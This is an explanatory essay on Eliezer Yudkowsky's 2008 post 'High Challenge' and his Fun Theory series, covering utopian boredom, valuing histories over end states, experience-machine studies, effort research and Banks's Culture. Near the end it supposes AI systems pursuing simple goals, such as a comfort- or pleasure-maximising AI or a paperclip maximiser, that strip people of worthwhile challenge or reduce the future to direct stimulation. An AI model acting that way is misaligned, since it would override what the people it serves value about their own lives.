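# High Challenge: Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against effortless utopias

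## Before the essay: why utopias seemed boring, and a first answer in 2002

*High Challenge* is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 19 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of very powerful AI. His posts later moved to LessWrong, a community site he started in 2009. Beshir names these two sites as the original centres of the online "rationalist" community in a summary of its ideas.

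*High Challenge* is about what people would do in a very good future. Yudkowsky argues that technology should remove drudgery but leave worthwhile difficulty in place, because people value doing some things, not only having them done. The essay belongs to a series on what he calls Fun Theory, the study of what would make a very good future worth living in. He calls such a future a "eutopia", from the Greek for "good place", as opposed to a utopia, which may only sound good when someone describes it.

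### Who would want to live there?

The complaint that utopias are dull is much older than Yudkowsky's series, and he credits George Orwell with a classic statement of it. Writing in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), Orwell granted that everybody wants to abolish poverty, disease, overwork and the other things H. G. Wells wanted to abolish. But he doubted that anyone wanted to live in the result, which he pictured as a garden suburb "infested by naked schoolmarms". He thought Jonathan Swift had done no better with the Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, who are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss", and that the Christian heaven, as people usually portray it, would attract nobody. Orwell did find a convincing picture of happiness in Dickens, whose Cratchit family enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat.

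Orwell's explanation was that people imagine happiness as relief from effort or pain. An overworked age therefore imagines heaven as endless rest, but once the rest is endless there is nothing left to be relieved from. Orwell wrote that most inventors of utopias resemble a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He said that human beings seem unable to describe happiness, and "perhaps" unable to imagine it, except by contrast, but he did not claim that lasting happiness is impossible. His evidence comes from novels, hymns and a painting by Bruegel, and it bears much more on what writers can depict than on what people could experience. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood without trying to foresee in detail where it leads.

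People who hope to live for centuries cannot put the question off so easily. Transhumanists want to use technology to push past human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, conservative critics routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against transhumanism and against cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Boredom could set in because minds that improved themselves enough might find every challenge known today trivial, or because superhuman machines might meet every need and leave no challenge for anyone.

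The best-known version among philosophers is Bernard Williams's essay *The Makropulos Case*. Williams based it on a play by Karel Čapek in which Elina Makropulos, after 342 years of life, has become bored and cold, refuses another dose of her serum and dies. The magazine *Cryonics* (1991) replied on behalf of the life-extension movement, and put Williams among the philosophers who act as "apologists for death". Alexandre Erler gave a milder answer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He accepted that eternal life might well be boring, but argued that some people would benefit from extra decades, such as late bloomers who find a real passion only in their sixties and people who want to make up for a poor start. That is a good case for a longer life, but it doesn't answer Williams's objection to an eternal one. *Would Immortality Be Desirable* (2012) points out that Williams was asking about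 a recognisably human life that goes on for ever, not a godlike one. His argument therefore doesn't cover someone whose mind kept growing, though she might not remain the person who had wanted to go on living.

### Good news and ordinary days

Yudkowsky explained why utopias seem dull in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, posted on 17 December 2008, two days before *High Challenge*. According to LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, he argued that people who try to picture a utopia imagine a single moment of good news, such as hearing that they need never work again, when they should imagine a typical moment of daily life ten years later. *31 Laws of Fun*, his January 2009 digest of the series, makes the same point with a tired and hungry peasant. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to the peasant at first, but two months later the gold is just paving and there is still nothing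 to fill the day.

*Prolegomena* describes another error, which is that people put things in their heavens that they believe they should enjoy but do not. Yudkowsky's example is singing hymns, which believers cannot call tedious because they are supposed to like praying. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* who had spent two years at a Bible college objected that this was a caricature. The reader wrote that the hymns in the Book of Revelation are sung during the apocalypse, and that the closing chapters, which describe the heavenly city, do not mention them. Another reader answered that the real target was the popular image of heaven. That seems right, so the example tells us little about what theologians have believed.

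A 1998 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*, gives some support to the idea that people make this error about good news. They asked 2,000 undergraduates in California and the Midwest how satisfied they were with their lives. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, although both groups had predicted that Californians would be happier. So people do overrate how much one conspicuous advantage will add to ordinary satisfaction. But the study compared two populations and didn't follow anyone through a change in their life, so it makes the diagnosis plausible without testing it.

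The toothache and the peasant have different implications, though they look like the same thought. If happiness is nothing but contrast, no change to the peasant's heaven will fix it. If the trouble is that nobody asked what happens there on an ordinary afternoon, then somebody can ask, and look for something to do there that stays good. For people who do not die, it has to stay good for a very long time. Yudkowsky had proposed a candidate almost seven years earlier.

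### A supply of problems that does not run out

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, dated 25 January 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) asked how much fun there is in the universe and whether anyone will ever run out of it. "Singularity" here means the arrival of minds smarter than human ones, up to superintelligence, which is a mind or machine far more capable than any human at nearly every task. He looked for just one activity that people would recognise as fun and that could go on for ever, without trying to define fun or list its kinds, because one inexhaustible kind would be enough to answer the worry about running out.

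His candidate is solving a complex novel problem, one that breaks down into subproblems and those into sub-subproblems. "Sphexishness", the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's word for blind repetition, threatens this. The word comes from the *Sphex* wasp, which will repeat the same nest-checking routine each time an experimenter disturbs it. Humans get bored because they notice when they are repeating themselves. A vastly better mind might notice repetition everywhere. It might see only the same few mechanical steps in its own workings, or it might generalise so well that all problems looked alike.

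Yudkowsky addresses the mechanical steps with a thought experiment in which Carol, a person of ordinary intelligence, carries out by hand the elementary operations of a computer running a superintelligence. The superintelligence is having fun, but Carol is soon bored because the operations repeat and she cannot see the larger pattern. A mind able to inspect and redesign itself could be in Carol's position with respect to its own parts. Yudkowsky answers that it would rarely look so closely, since watching every computation takes many more computations, and that it could simply switch off boredom at that level. He sees nothing wrong with this, because the human visual cortex does not tire of processing images either. He kept the idea in *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009), where he exempts both the lowest level of a mind and its most general principles from boredom and looks for novelty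 in between.

The worry about generalising is harder, and he illustrates it with the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like the Cube has to solve some deep problems to work it out, and enjoys it. Solving another scrambled Cube by the same method may be relaxing, but most of the fun is gone. To have more, the player has to invent a new game, such as looking at a Cube that is only a few turns from solved and finding exactly those turns. A smarter player runs out of fun sooner. A four-dimensional version of the puzzle is a totally new problem to a human, but an enhanced mind recognises it as one it has already solved.

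Yudkowsky accepts that smarter minds get bored faster with any given problem, but he denies that they get bored faster overall. Humans tire of puzzles that would occupy an ape for years, but they also have mathematics and opera, which are beyond any ape. Each increase in intelligence makes the old problems boring and a larger set of new ones available. He suggests that this "fun space" of available problems grows exponentially while intelligence grows linearly.

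The number of possible problems does grow exponentially with the length of the description allowed, since each added binary digit doubles the number of possible descriptions. But the amount of fun available depends on how many problems a mind can understand and has not yet seen through. Greater intelligence raises that number by bringing new problems within reach, and lowers it by revealing that problems that seemed different are the same. Yudkowsky says he lacks the mathematics to show which effect is larger. His evidence is the record of one species moving up one level of intelligence. This counts against the fear that every small gain in fun must require an enormous gain in intelligence, but it is weak support for a law about all higher levels.

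People might not care about abstract puzzles, even an endless supply of them, so Yudkowsky adds a requirement of emotional involvement. His example is food. Evolution made fat taste good when fat was scarce, and tastes, smells and textures combine into a huge number of possible meals. But that number is finite, and eating is no longer the reward for an achievement, as it was for people who had to hunt first. A person who had become an upload, a mind running on a computer, could eat a million bags of virtual potato chips without gaining weight, or work through every good meal there is. She could attach her appetite to a wholly new sense, but she would tire of it just as fast if it were no richer than taste. Or she could switch on the pleasure directly with no experience attached, which Yudkowsky calls the least enlightened course.

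Yudkowsky would rather attach strong drives to problems that keep growing. Solvers should get pleasure from subtasks and sub-subtasks, not only from finishing, and tension should rise as they near each subgoal. Meals already work this way, since we enjoy the smelling and chewing instead of getting a lump sum of pleasure for the calories. The rewarded subtasks must also vary enough that the solver keeps meeting new patterns, or the work will become repetitive again. Social feelings can be attached in the same way to multiplayer games that keep getting more complex.

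Yudkowsky overreaches a little when he calls emotional involvement in an expanding space of new problems a "necessary and sufficient condition" for inexhaustible fun of an acceptable kind. He began by looking for only a sufficient condition and said that other types of fun might exist, and he doesn't rule them out before making the stronger claim.

### What the 2002 answer conceded

Yudkowsky also admits that his assumption that future minds will keep much of the human mental design is shaky. He concedes that replacing the drive to eat with a drive to solve puzzles is arbitrary from a broad enough perspective, but argues that it would still be an improvement because our present appetites are also arbitrary and repetitive. He adds that if there is an objective morality, the whole idea of fun might be irrelevant.

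Yudkowsky has the most trouble with altruism. In a world that has become safe, nobody will save a loved one's life, because no loved one will be in danger. A person can be helped only if she badly wants something she cannot get alone. His example is a partner who longs to conquer a kingdom in *EverQuest*, an online role-playing game. The help matters only if failure would make her unhappy, so the safe world must keep some of what he calls "managed unhappiness". The alternative is to adjust people's feelings until giving a large benefit satisfies them as much as averting a disaster. He also considers staging rescues in virtual reality and erasing the rescuer's memory so that the danger feels real, but he doubts that a person without her memories is still the one who consented. Letting her remember that the victim is a puppet, while making her feel desperate anyway, is too close to self-delusion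 for him. He settles for a world where altruism is rare, provided that everyone gets at least one chance at it. He is happy to lose fears tied to personal danger altogether, remarking that life is no less meaningful for someone who is never afraid of snakes.

These adjustments supply an answer to Orwell, though *Prolegomena* does not depend on it. Yudkowsky says that nobody can write a story about daily life after the Singularity that present-day readers will enjoy as much as one set in their own world, because human emotions are suited to a hostile universe. If so, a utopia could make a poor story and still be a fine place to live. This may be partly right, but it is convenient for a utopian to believe, since it rules out the most obvious test, asking people whether they would like to go.

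All of this concerns whether challenge can last. Even if it can, that doesn't show that a life without challenge would be worse. A mind designed without the capacity for boredom could feel steady pleasure and do nothing, and it wouldn't be bored either. The 2002 essay rules out such a mind by assumption, because its goal is fun that is "philosophically acceptable" and it treats "blissing out" as the thing to avoid. It gives someone who sees nothing wrong with bliss no reason to reconsider.

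By the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky had stated the missing value outright. He wrote in *Beyond the Reach of God* that he did not want to become "a simple wanting-thing" that never has to plan, act or think, and that a good life does not consist in forming goals and having them instantly fulfilled. He added that even a Friendly AI might not respond to every request. "Friendly AI" was his term in those years for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for people, which is now usually called "aligned". His remark shifts the question from whether a utopia would be boring to how much an AI should help, because granting every wish at once might do people a disservice.

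## December 2008: the argument of "High Challenge", step by step

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky uses computer games to examine the problem of too much help. He starts from a familiar prophecy in which machines do all the work, even intellectual work such as engineering, and people sit back and own the capital. Anyone who worries about boredom is told that people will play computer games far better than today's.

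### From hard games to a screen that says "YOU WIN"

But games take effort, so in this future somebody will write a program that takes over whenever the player gets stuck or bored. Having one programmer make the game harder while another makes it easier looks wasteful, and it would be simpler to sell an easier game. If people play to collect gold and experience points, the rewards for progress in role-playing games, an easier game gives them more per hour and should be more fun. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to a player staring forever at the words "YOU WIN" on a screen, and Yudkowsky adds that perhaps a robot could do that too.

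Hardly anyone wants to end up there, so one of the steps must be wrong. The weak step is the assumption that people play for the gold. One blog reader strongly disliked that sentence, though they saw that Yudkowsky had stated it only to refute it. This reader played difficult games to get better at them. Another posted a link to *Progress Quest*, a joke role-playing game that plays itself while its owner watches. Yudkowsky concludes that futurists should stop talking about "getting rid of work" and talk instead about "removing low-quality work to make way for high-quality work".

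He also asks what a computer game is "except synthetic work", a comparison readers had good reason to resist. A commenter wrote in 2025 that games and work share a few features but differ hugely. Comments from 2008 had already described some of these differences. A man who had spent just over 1,000 hours playing the online game *World of Warcraft* liked it because its goals and measures of progress were clear, unlike those of real life. A father who loved fighting could do it in the game without risking injury. Another player, who had written scripts to automate the dull parts, noticed that an extraordinarily efficient method counts as an invention in the real world but as cheating in a game. This last difference is the deepest, because a worker is usually right to look for a way around the effort, whereas a player has agreed not to. The philosopher Bernard Suits had based a definition of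 games on such agreements.

So games are not simply work in another form, but Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that some of what people now do as work is worth doing for itself, so that they would lose something if it vanished. The regress is also easier to escape than he suggests, because people can stop at the second step and play hard games. One commenter asked why people shouldn't "waste effort" on advanced games if it is fun and the important work is getting done anyway.

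Real players accept help selectively. Commenters pointed out that *World of Warcraft* players had add-ons to look up items and track auction prices, but that some still planned their evenings around raids, which need preparation, strategy and up to 40 people. They used software for the drudgery but kept the challenge, much as Yudkowsky recommends. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a fan of that older game quoted Yudkowsky's advice and complained that *World of Warcraft* had removed all the work and "thrown the baby out with the bathwater". People evidently disagree about which effort is drudgery, and Yudkowsky offers no test for distinguishing it from worthwhile effort.

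### Valuing an outcome and valuing a history

Yudkowsky argues that some goals cannot serve as the long-run meaning of a life because a person can achieve them and then has nothing left to do. He wants goals that are "good to pursue and not just good to satisfy". To describe them, he distinguishes a 3D state, which is how the world is arranged at one time, from a 4D state, which adds time and so is a whole stretch of history.

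A little notation makes the difference exact. Let a history h be a series of states, h = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ). A 3D valuation looks only at the last one:

U(h) = u(sₙ)

A 4D valuation looks at all of them:

U(h) = v(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ)

Two histories that reach the same end state by different routes always have the same value under the 3D valuation, but they can have different values under the 4D valuation.

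One commenter doubted that this distinction was meaningful. Brains store memories physically, so a person's memories are already part of the final state, and a 3D valuation can depend on them. But suppose that Ann and Beth wake up with the same tired legs, the same medal and the same memory of winning yesterday's race. Ann ran the race, but Beth slept all day while a surgeon implanted the memory and accomplices forged the records. u depends only on how things stand this morning, so it must give both women's histories the same value. Anyone who thinks that Ann did something worthwhile and Beth did not has a preference that u cannot express. The commenter could coherently reply that Beth's history is just as good as Ann's, but that is an opinion about what has value and doesn't show that the two kinds of valuation are the same.

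A more technical version of the objection assumes that the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible. A complete description of the present would then fix the past, so Ann's world would have to differ from Beth's somewhere, perhaps in the positions of some air molecules. Any 4D valuation could therefore be rewritten as a function of the complete final state. But the rewritten function would give weight to those molecules only because they reveal who ran, so the preference would still be about the race.

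Yudkowsky is wrong to treat 4D valuations as equivalent to "valuable ongoing processes". The wish to run one marathon honestly depends on how one reaches the finish, but a runner can satisfy it in an afternoon. Another commenter came closer to the missing idea by citing James Carse's book *Finite and Infinite Games* and observing that a game of basketball ends after an hour while the sport goes on. A goal that lasts many centuries needs both a route that matters and a supply of new things to do. For that supply, Yudkowsky still relies on his 2002 argument about problems that never run out. A 4D valuation also doesn't have to favour doing over feeling. The total pleasure in a life, p(s₀) + p(s₁) + … + p(sₙ), depends on the whole history, and somebody who lay still and felt wonderful could score very highly on it.

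### A cancer cure for thirty dollars

Yudkowsky accepts that sometimes only the outcome matters. He imagines a researcher who has spent twenty years working towards a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends and allies. An alien superintelligence then offers the finished cure for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says the researcher should "shut up and take it", because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun someone else might have solving the problem.

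The case for accepting the offer doesn't need so strict a rule. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if the researchers turned the offer down and needed another twenty years, about 200 million people would die at the present rate. Suppose that accepting it deprived 100,000 scientists of twenty years of absorbing work each. Turning it down would then preserve two million years of satisfying work and allow 200 million deaths, or a hundred deaths for each year of work. A person could value challenge very highly and still find that trade monstrous.

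But the concession applies beyond cancer. Much of the demanding work people admire exists because somebody is ill, hungry, cold or in danger, and by the same reasoning, a doctor or a flood engineer should accept the alien's help. One commenter looked forward to a time when "all the problems where winning is what counts have been won". The activities left would be those in which nobody suffers if they go slowly or fail, such as sport, art, some kinds of inquiry and games. Yudkowsky calls curing cancer a worthwhile activity for people today but an implausible goal for a galactic civilisation. The high-quality work he has in mind will therefore have to look much more like play than like most of the work people are now proud of.

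### The happy blob

If the valuable process need not be an activity, it could be passive, as in what Yudkowsky calls the Buddhist Heaven. He says he isn't sure how to build a mind that only experiences. Human brains evolved to solve problems, and even someone lying idle in bed thinks with those problem-solving parts. He asks how much of a brain, apart from its pleasure centres, one could remove and still have a subject who feels pleasure, but declines to answer.

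His real reason is simply that he "wouldn't actually prefer to be a passive experiencer." He does not appeal to human nature, because natural selection building people to do things doesn't mean they ought to keep doing them. He distinguishes human nature, which is what people are, from "humane nature", which is what they wish they were. "A happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become," he writes, and he considers that wish a justification in itself.

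This is more careful than an argument from biology, but it can persuade only people who share that wish on reflection, and some of his readers did not. One of them, Kaj, argued that people turned into "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel nothing but pleasure, would never want it to stop. A reader called Emile replied that people whose brains had been replaced by jelly wouldn't object either, and that a "wireheaded" brain, one whose pleasure centres are stimulated directly, no longer works. That drew the question of what it no longer works for, since it can still have experiences. Emile is right that a mind's approval of its condition proves little when the procedure would have produced that approval anyway. But a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, can say much the same about our love of activity, because natural selection would have produced it whether or not activity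 was good.

Hedonists also don't have to recommend the blob. The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, proposes "gradients of bliss" in which people still have reasons to act because some delightful states are better than others. People in Pearce's future could climb mountains and prove theorems, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about why that would be good. For a hedonist, climbing matters because of how it makes people feel, and nothing of value would be lost if they lay still instead and felt better.

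### Who would leave the experience machine?

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised a test of this disagreement in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers took the refusal as proof that people care about more than how life feels. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that someone in love can reasonably want a real lover rather than a convincing chatbot, even if she would never find out.

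Refusal could also come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, tested this by reversing the scenario. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 13% chose to return, compared with 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. For comparison, Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students, or 84%, chose reality in Nozick's original version.

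If contact with reality were all that mattered to people, it should not make so much difference where they start. But the most striking figure, that only 13% chose reality, calls for caution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives it as the result of the reversal, but it comes from the prison version, in which people had an excellent reason to stay in the machine, and it represents three of 24 participants. Weijers also credits a critic named Smith with the objection that anyone who leaves the machine gives up every relationship they have known, so staying may show attachment to people as much as inertia.

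Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% of the students said that Boris should choose the machine. But life in the machine would also be vastly more enjoyable for Boris, so people who valued reality could still have decided that the extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally long and equally happy and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them. Of these, 73 (90%) picked reality.

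Rowland's questionnaire had no box for "it makes no difference", which is what a convinced hedonist should answer. This flaw is less severe than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims, because Rowland asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 described the two lives as equally good. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the boxes. A better objection is that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism can pick reality, since Boris loses nothing by it. Together, the studies suggest that many people place some value on reality itself but will trade it for enough pleasure. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, still attributes the reluctance to plug in to psychological factors, and adds risk aversion to them.

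None of this tests the happy blob. In both Boris studies, the machine supplied the feeling of striving for goals and facing tough situations without the real striving. The studies therefore provide evidence about whether people want their challenges to be real, but little evidence about whether people would accept a life with no challenge.

### Running the race oneself

Yudkowsky uses a race to explain what a real challenge requires. The other racers must be real. The runner must have a real chance of winning or losing, by which he means that no outside intelligence has picked the winner in advance, even if physics is deterministic. She must run with her own skill and willpower, not just press a button marked "Win". She must also be conscious. An unconscious process could carry out a skeleton imitation of the race trillions of times a second, and none of those races would have the value of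 hers. Yudkowsky sums up the requirements as "the journey, the destination and the traveler".

Some commenters thought people could do without a goal. One, who enjoyed baking fruitcakes, suggested leaving any goal that really mattered to AIs and doing the enjoyable parts for their own sake. Others wanted a stronger condition than Yudkowsky's. One player said that the possibility of failure wasn't enough, and that games were fun only if they involved failing repeatedly before getting good. The fruitcake proposal suits baking better than racing, since a runner who didn't care at all about finishing ahead would hardly be competing. But she needs to care about winning only while she runs, and nothing outside the race has to depend on the result. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because people could still have such challenges if superintelligences handled everything with wider consequences.

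In an odd aside, he then says that runners never designed their own leg muscles, so they race with strength that isn't theirs, and that a contest between robot cars would be a purer contest between the cars' designers. Several readers objected that nobody designed their own brain either. One added that people inherit unequal amounts of willpower, so measuring effort wouldn't make a contest fair. This reader also argued that if everyone kept redesigning their minds, they would either converge on the same design, making the contest dull, or carry their original advantages forward, perhaps amplified. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "purer", not "pure". He granted that nobody can make themselves from nothing, but said that someone who has rewritten her own mind understands and owns more of what she competes with.

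That answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the worry about inherited advantages. The aside was unnecessary anyway, because the race example needs the effort to be the runner's own, and it can be hers even though she didn't design her muscles. People do not think less of a marathon because the runner was born with her legs, but they would if she took a taxi.

### Does effort feel bad?

The largest body of evidence suggests that people generally find effort unpleasant, which makes the appeal of challenge harder for a hedonist to explain than if they simply enjoyed it. David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people carried out 358 mental tasks, from flight simulations to surgery. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how hard they had to work and how frustrated they felt,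 on scales that run to 100. Tasks that scored ten points higher on effort scored, on average, 8.5 points higher on frustration. The link was weaker in studies from Asia, but it hardly varied with people's education or with whether a task gave them feedback or room to make their own decisions.

David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and that people play chess despite the effort and not because of it. They think that rewards such as winning and a sense of mastery outweigh the unpleasantness. Their data do not settle this. They compared the average scores of groups, so the slope doesn't show that a given person feels worse as she tries harder, and they could not establish which feeling causes the other. Few of the tasks closely resembled a challenge taken up for its own sake. Only 22 affected other people or had a real-world outcome, and only 11 paid people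 according to how well they did.

In a published reply, *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argued that the effort question measures how difficult a task is, and that the sample may include no thinking that people had started on their own initiative. Two experiments with 902 participants, reported in *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025), support the first objection. People read several demanding passages, then rated how much effort the task had required and how much they had chosen to invest. Required effort was associated with feeling unpleasant and depleted, and invested effort with feeling pleasant and motivated.

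Even if all effort were unpleasant, Yudkowsky could still be right, because he claims that real effort makes some activities more worth doing, and an activity can be worth doing while it feels bad. Bijleveld himself told Radboud University that hard work makes its results more meaningful, and that AI may sometimes take that meaning away. The finding would not refute hedonism either, since the pleasure of mastery might outweigh the strain. It matters more for the slide towards the "YOU WIN" screen, because if effort is unpleasant while it lasts, a player may press the help button at each hard moment and still wish, at the end, that she had beaten the game herself.

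## 2009 to 2012: from a value for people to an aim for AI

Yudkowsky doubted that leaving the help button alone was enough for a player who would regret using it. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists *High Challenge* second in the series, and several later posts clarify what it left vague. One of them, *Harmful Options*, is about help that people turn down.

### An easy way out that nobody takes

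Yudkowsky imagines a computer game in which a corridor alongside each level leads past all the enemies to the goal and provides every item the player would have won by fighting. He suspects the game would be less fun even for someone who never used the corridor. *31 Laws of Fun* states the general rule that a bypass makes a challenge feel less real "even if the cheat is diligently refused".

He drew some support from research on choice. People feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may dwell on the thirteen she passed up. A reader soon pointed to evidence that large menus don't reliably have this effect. But the corridor, unlike a larger menu, changes what the player's effort achieves, because she no longer has to fight to reach the goal. Players' own reports suggest that this is a real drawback but often a bearable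 one. One player felt tempted to lower the difficulty of *Skyrim* after every hard battle, yet still found the harder setting more satisfying overall.

If unused options can do harm, someone might be tempted to remove them, and Robin Hanson asked whom people should trust to do that. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in taking options away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, but he left open what a far wiser being might do.

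### New problems and familiar tools

Difficulty alone doesn't make a challenge worthwhile. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and has altered his mind to find the work enthralling. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one leg if he could learn something from it. On this view, a good challenge is neither trivial nor impossible for a particular mind, and still has something to teach it. Learning changes what counts as trivial or impossible, much as growing intelligence did in the 2002 essay.

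This refines the 2002 argument that problems never run out. Yudkowsky now says that fun space need not grow exponentially. For a mind of N bits, the number of enjoyable problems could grow as slowly as N² and still exceed what anyone could solve before outgrowing that level of intelligence. A brain of 10¹⁵ bits would then have 10³⁰ problems, and solving them all at one per second would take about 3 × 10²² years. As in 2002, he has no proof of the growth rate. *Artificial Fun* (2016), by Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy, later discussed which non-boring activities are open to different kinds of mind.

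He also mentions the Busy Beaver numbers, which give the most steps that a simple idealised computer with N internal states can run before it stops. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No single program can compute the whole sequence, which Yudkowsky calls suggestive but not conclusive evidence that there is always some new kind of behaviour to discover. He admits that studying slightly larger machines until the end of time may not sound like an exciting life.

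The next requirement, which concerns the solver's own powers, comes from *Living By Your Own Strength*, which Yudkowsky published on 22 December 2008. According to a summary LessWrong readers used when they reran the post, he observed that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, while people now depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He accepted that today's civilisation needs specialists, but thought a richer one could use some of its surplus to let people build up new strengths of their own.

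One reader replied that our ancestors divided their labour too. Another asked who would want to make all her own tools when she could buy good ones from an expert and get on with her life. This complaint is fair, because the essay's standard is stricter than the one in *High Challenge*, where the runner had to use her own skill and willpower but didn't have to make her own shoes.

### What is wrong with the Culture?

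Yudkowsky applied these ideas to the Culture, the society of Iain M. Banks's novels, in which benevolent superintelligences called Minds supply humans with everything. Its people are healthy and beautiful, and usually choose to die after about four hundred years. In *Amputation of Destiny*, posted on 29 December 2008, he calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fictional utopias, then lists what the Culture lacks, starting with High Challenge and Complex Novelty. Its games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences for the players. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. People also don't seem to get smarter with age, and Yudkowsky suspects that this is connected with their decision to die.

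But he considers the Minds the main problem, and compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Aslan musters the army and defeats the White Witch, so the four children who are meant to be the heroes are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to take over as main characters.

Yudkowsky wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that makes for a good life, rather than to ban superhuman minds. He also wants the first superintelligence to be unconscious if possible, partly so that its makers don't create a new kind of person who takes humanity's place before humanity has had a say. If people with ordinary human emotions must live alongside Minds, he sees two options: keep the Minds away from human activities or give people different emotions.

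The Culture's reply is that its people find purpose in helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky rejects this for the same reason he would accept the alien's cancer cure. Rescue is a job to finish as fast as possible, and the Minds can do it faster than people can. A small role doesn't give anyone a purpose if a Mind could fill it better in a moment.

Some of his commenters defended the Culture. One argued that humans need the Minds to stop would-be conquerors, who have ruined so many real societies. Another recalled a scene from Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it easily could, but argues that this takes nothing away from his achievement, just as people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. A third mentioned that people still hold chess tournaments.

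The need for protection is a reason to have powerful guardians, but an unconscious machine could do that job. The chess example is better. Computers have beaten the strongest human players since the 1990s, and the game is still popular, so the existence of a superior player evidently doesn't spoil a contest between people. This supports the composer's Mind. But tournaments also forbid competitors to consult a computer, which keeps superior players out of the game and supports Yudkowsky's remedy.

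A reader called Zubon spotted a difficulty with Yudkowsky's own alternative. If people can grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will be overshadowed. Yudkowsky suggested that a single controlling power could isolate people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time. A later commenter objected that this would split society into groups that couldn't easily meet. Either way, a future without Minds in leading roles would still need something powerful to enforce its rules.

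Making an AI unconscious doesn't protect challenge either. A machine with no inner life wouldn't compete with anyone for the role of hero, but it could still solve every problem before people got to it. So whether any challenge is left for people depends on the machine's goals.

### Leaving challenge out of an AI's goal

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for writing about fun. He wanted people to have a future they could look forward to, and he wanted to show that a benevolent designer would not have made the present world. He also wanted readers to see how many properties a worthwhile life needs, because an AI whose goals left out even a few of them could produce a future with hardly any value.

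This is why the LessWrong Wiki calls the series part of the "complexity of value" thesis, which holds that what people care about cannot be reduced to one simple quantity such as pleasure. People who imagine a future run by machines tend to leave out a few obviously human details, such as a liking for peanut butter, but still picture beings who get bored and enjoy finishing a task. Yudkowsky argues that these are human traits too, and that an AI won't have them unless somebody puts them there.

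*In Praise of Boredom* gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI will spend time looking for better methods, but it will search less as the improvements get smaller, and eventually it will repeat the best method it has found for as long as it can. It explores only to make more paperclips, whereas people also want novelty for its own sake.

An AI that maximised comfort would also remove worthwhile challenges along with drudgery, because strain and the risk of failure both reduce comfort. An AI that maximised pleasure would keep a challenge only when nothing else produced as much pleasure for the same resources. Direct stimulation of the brain would probably need fewer resources. The result would be the "YOU WIN" screen on a very large scale, even though the AI had not malfunctioned.

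The argument works against simple goals if challenge has value of its own, but it can't establish that challenge does. A hedonist would be content with the second AI. Even if challenge has value of its own, leaving it out might not ruin everything, because that depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose a life has three goods, challenge, friendship and novelty, each scored from 0 to 1. With challenge at 0 and the others at 1, adding the scores gives 2 out of a possible 3, but multiplying them gives 0. MacAskill (2025) discusses the multiplying case in *Better Futures* as part of an argument that a eutopia is fragile. Yudkowsky similarly says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. Challenge is not on that list, and a future without it might be disappointing but still have a good deal of value.

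### How to help without taking over

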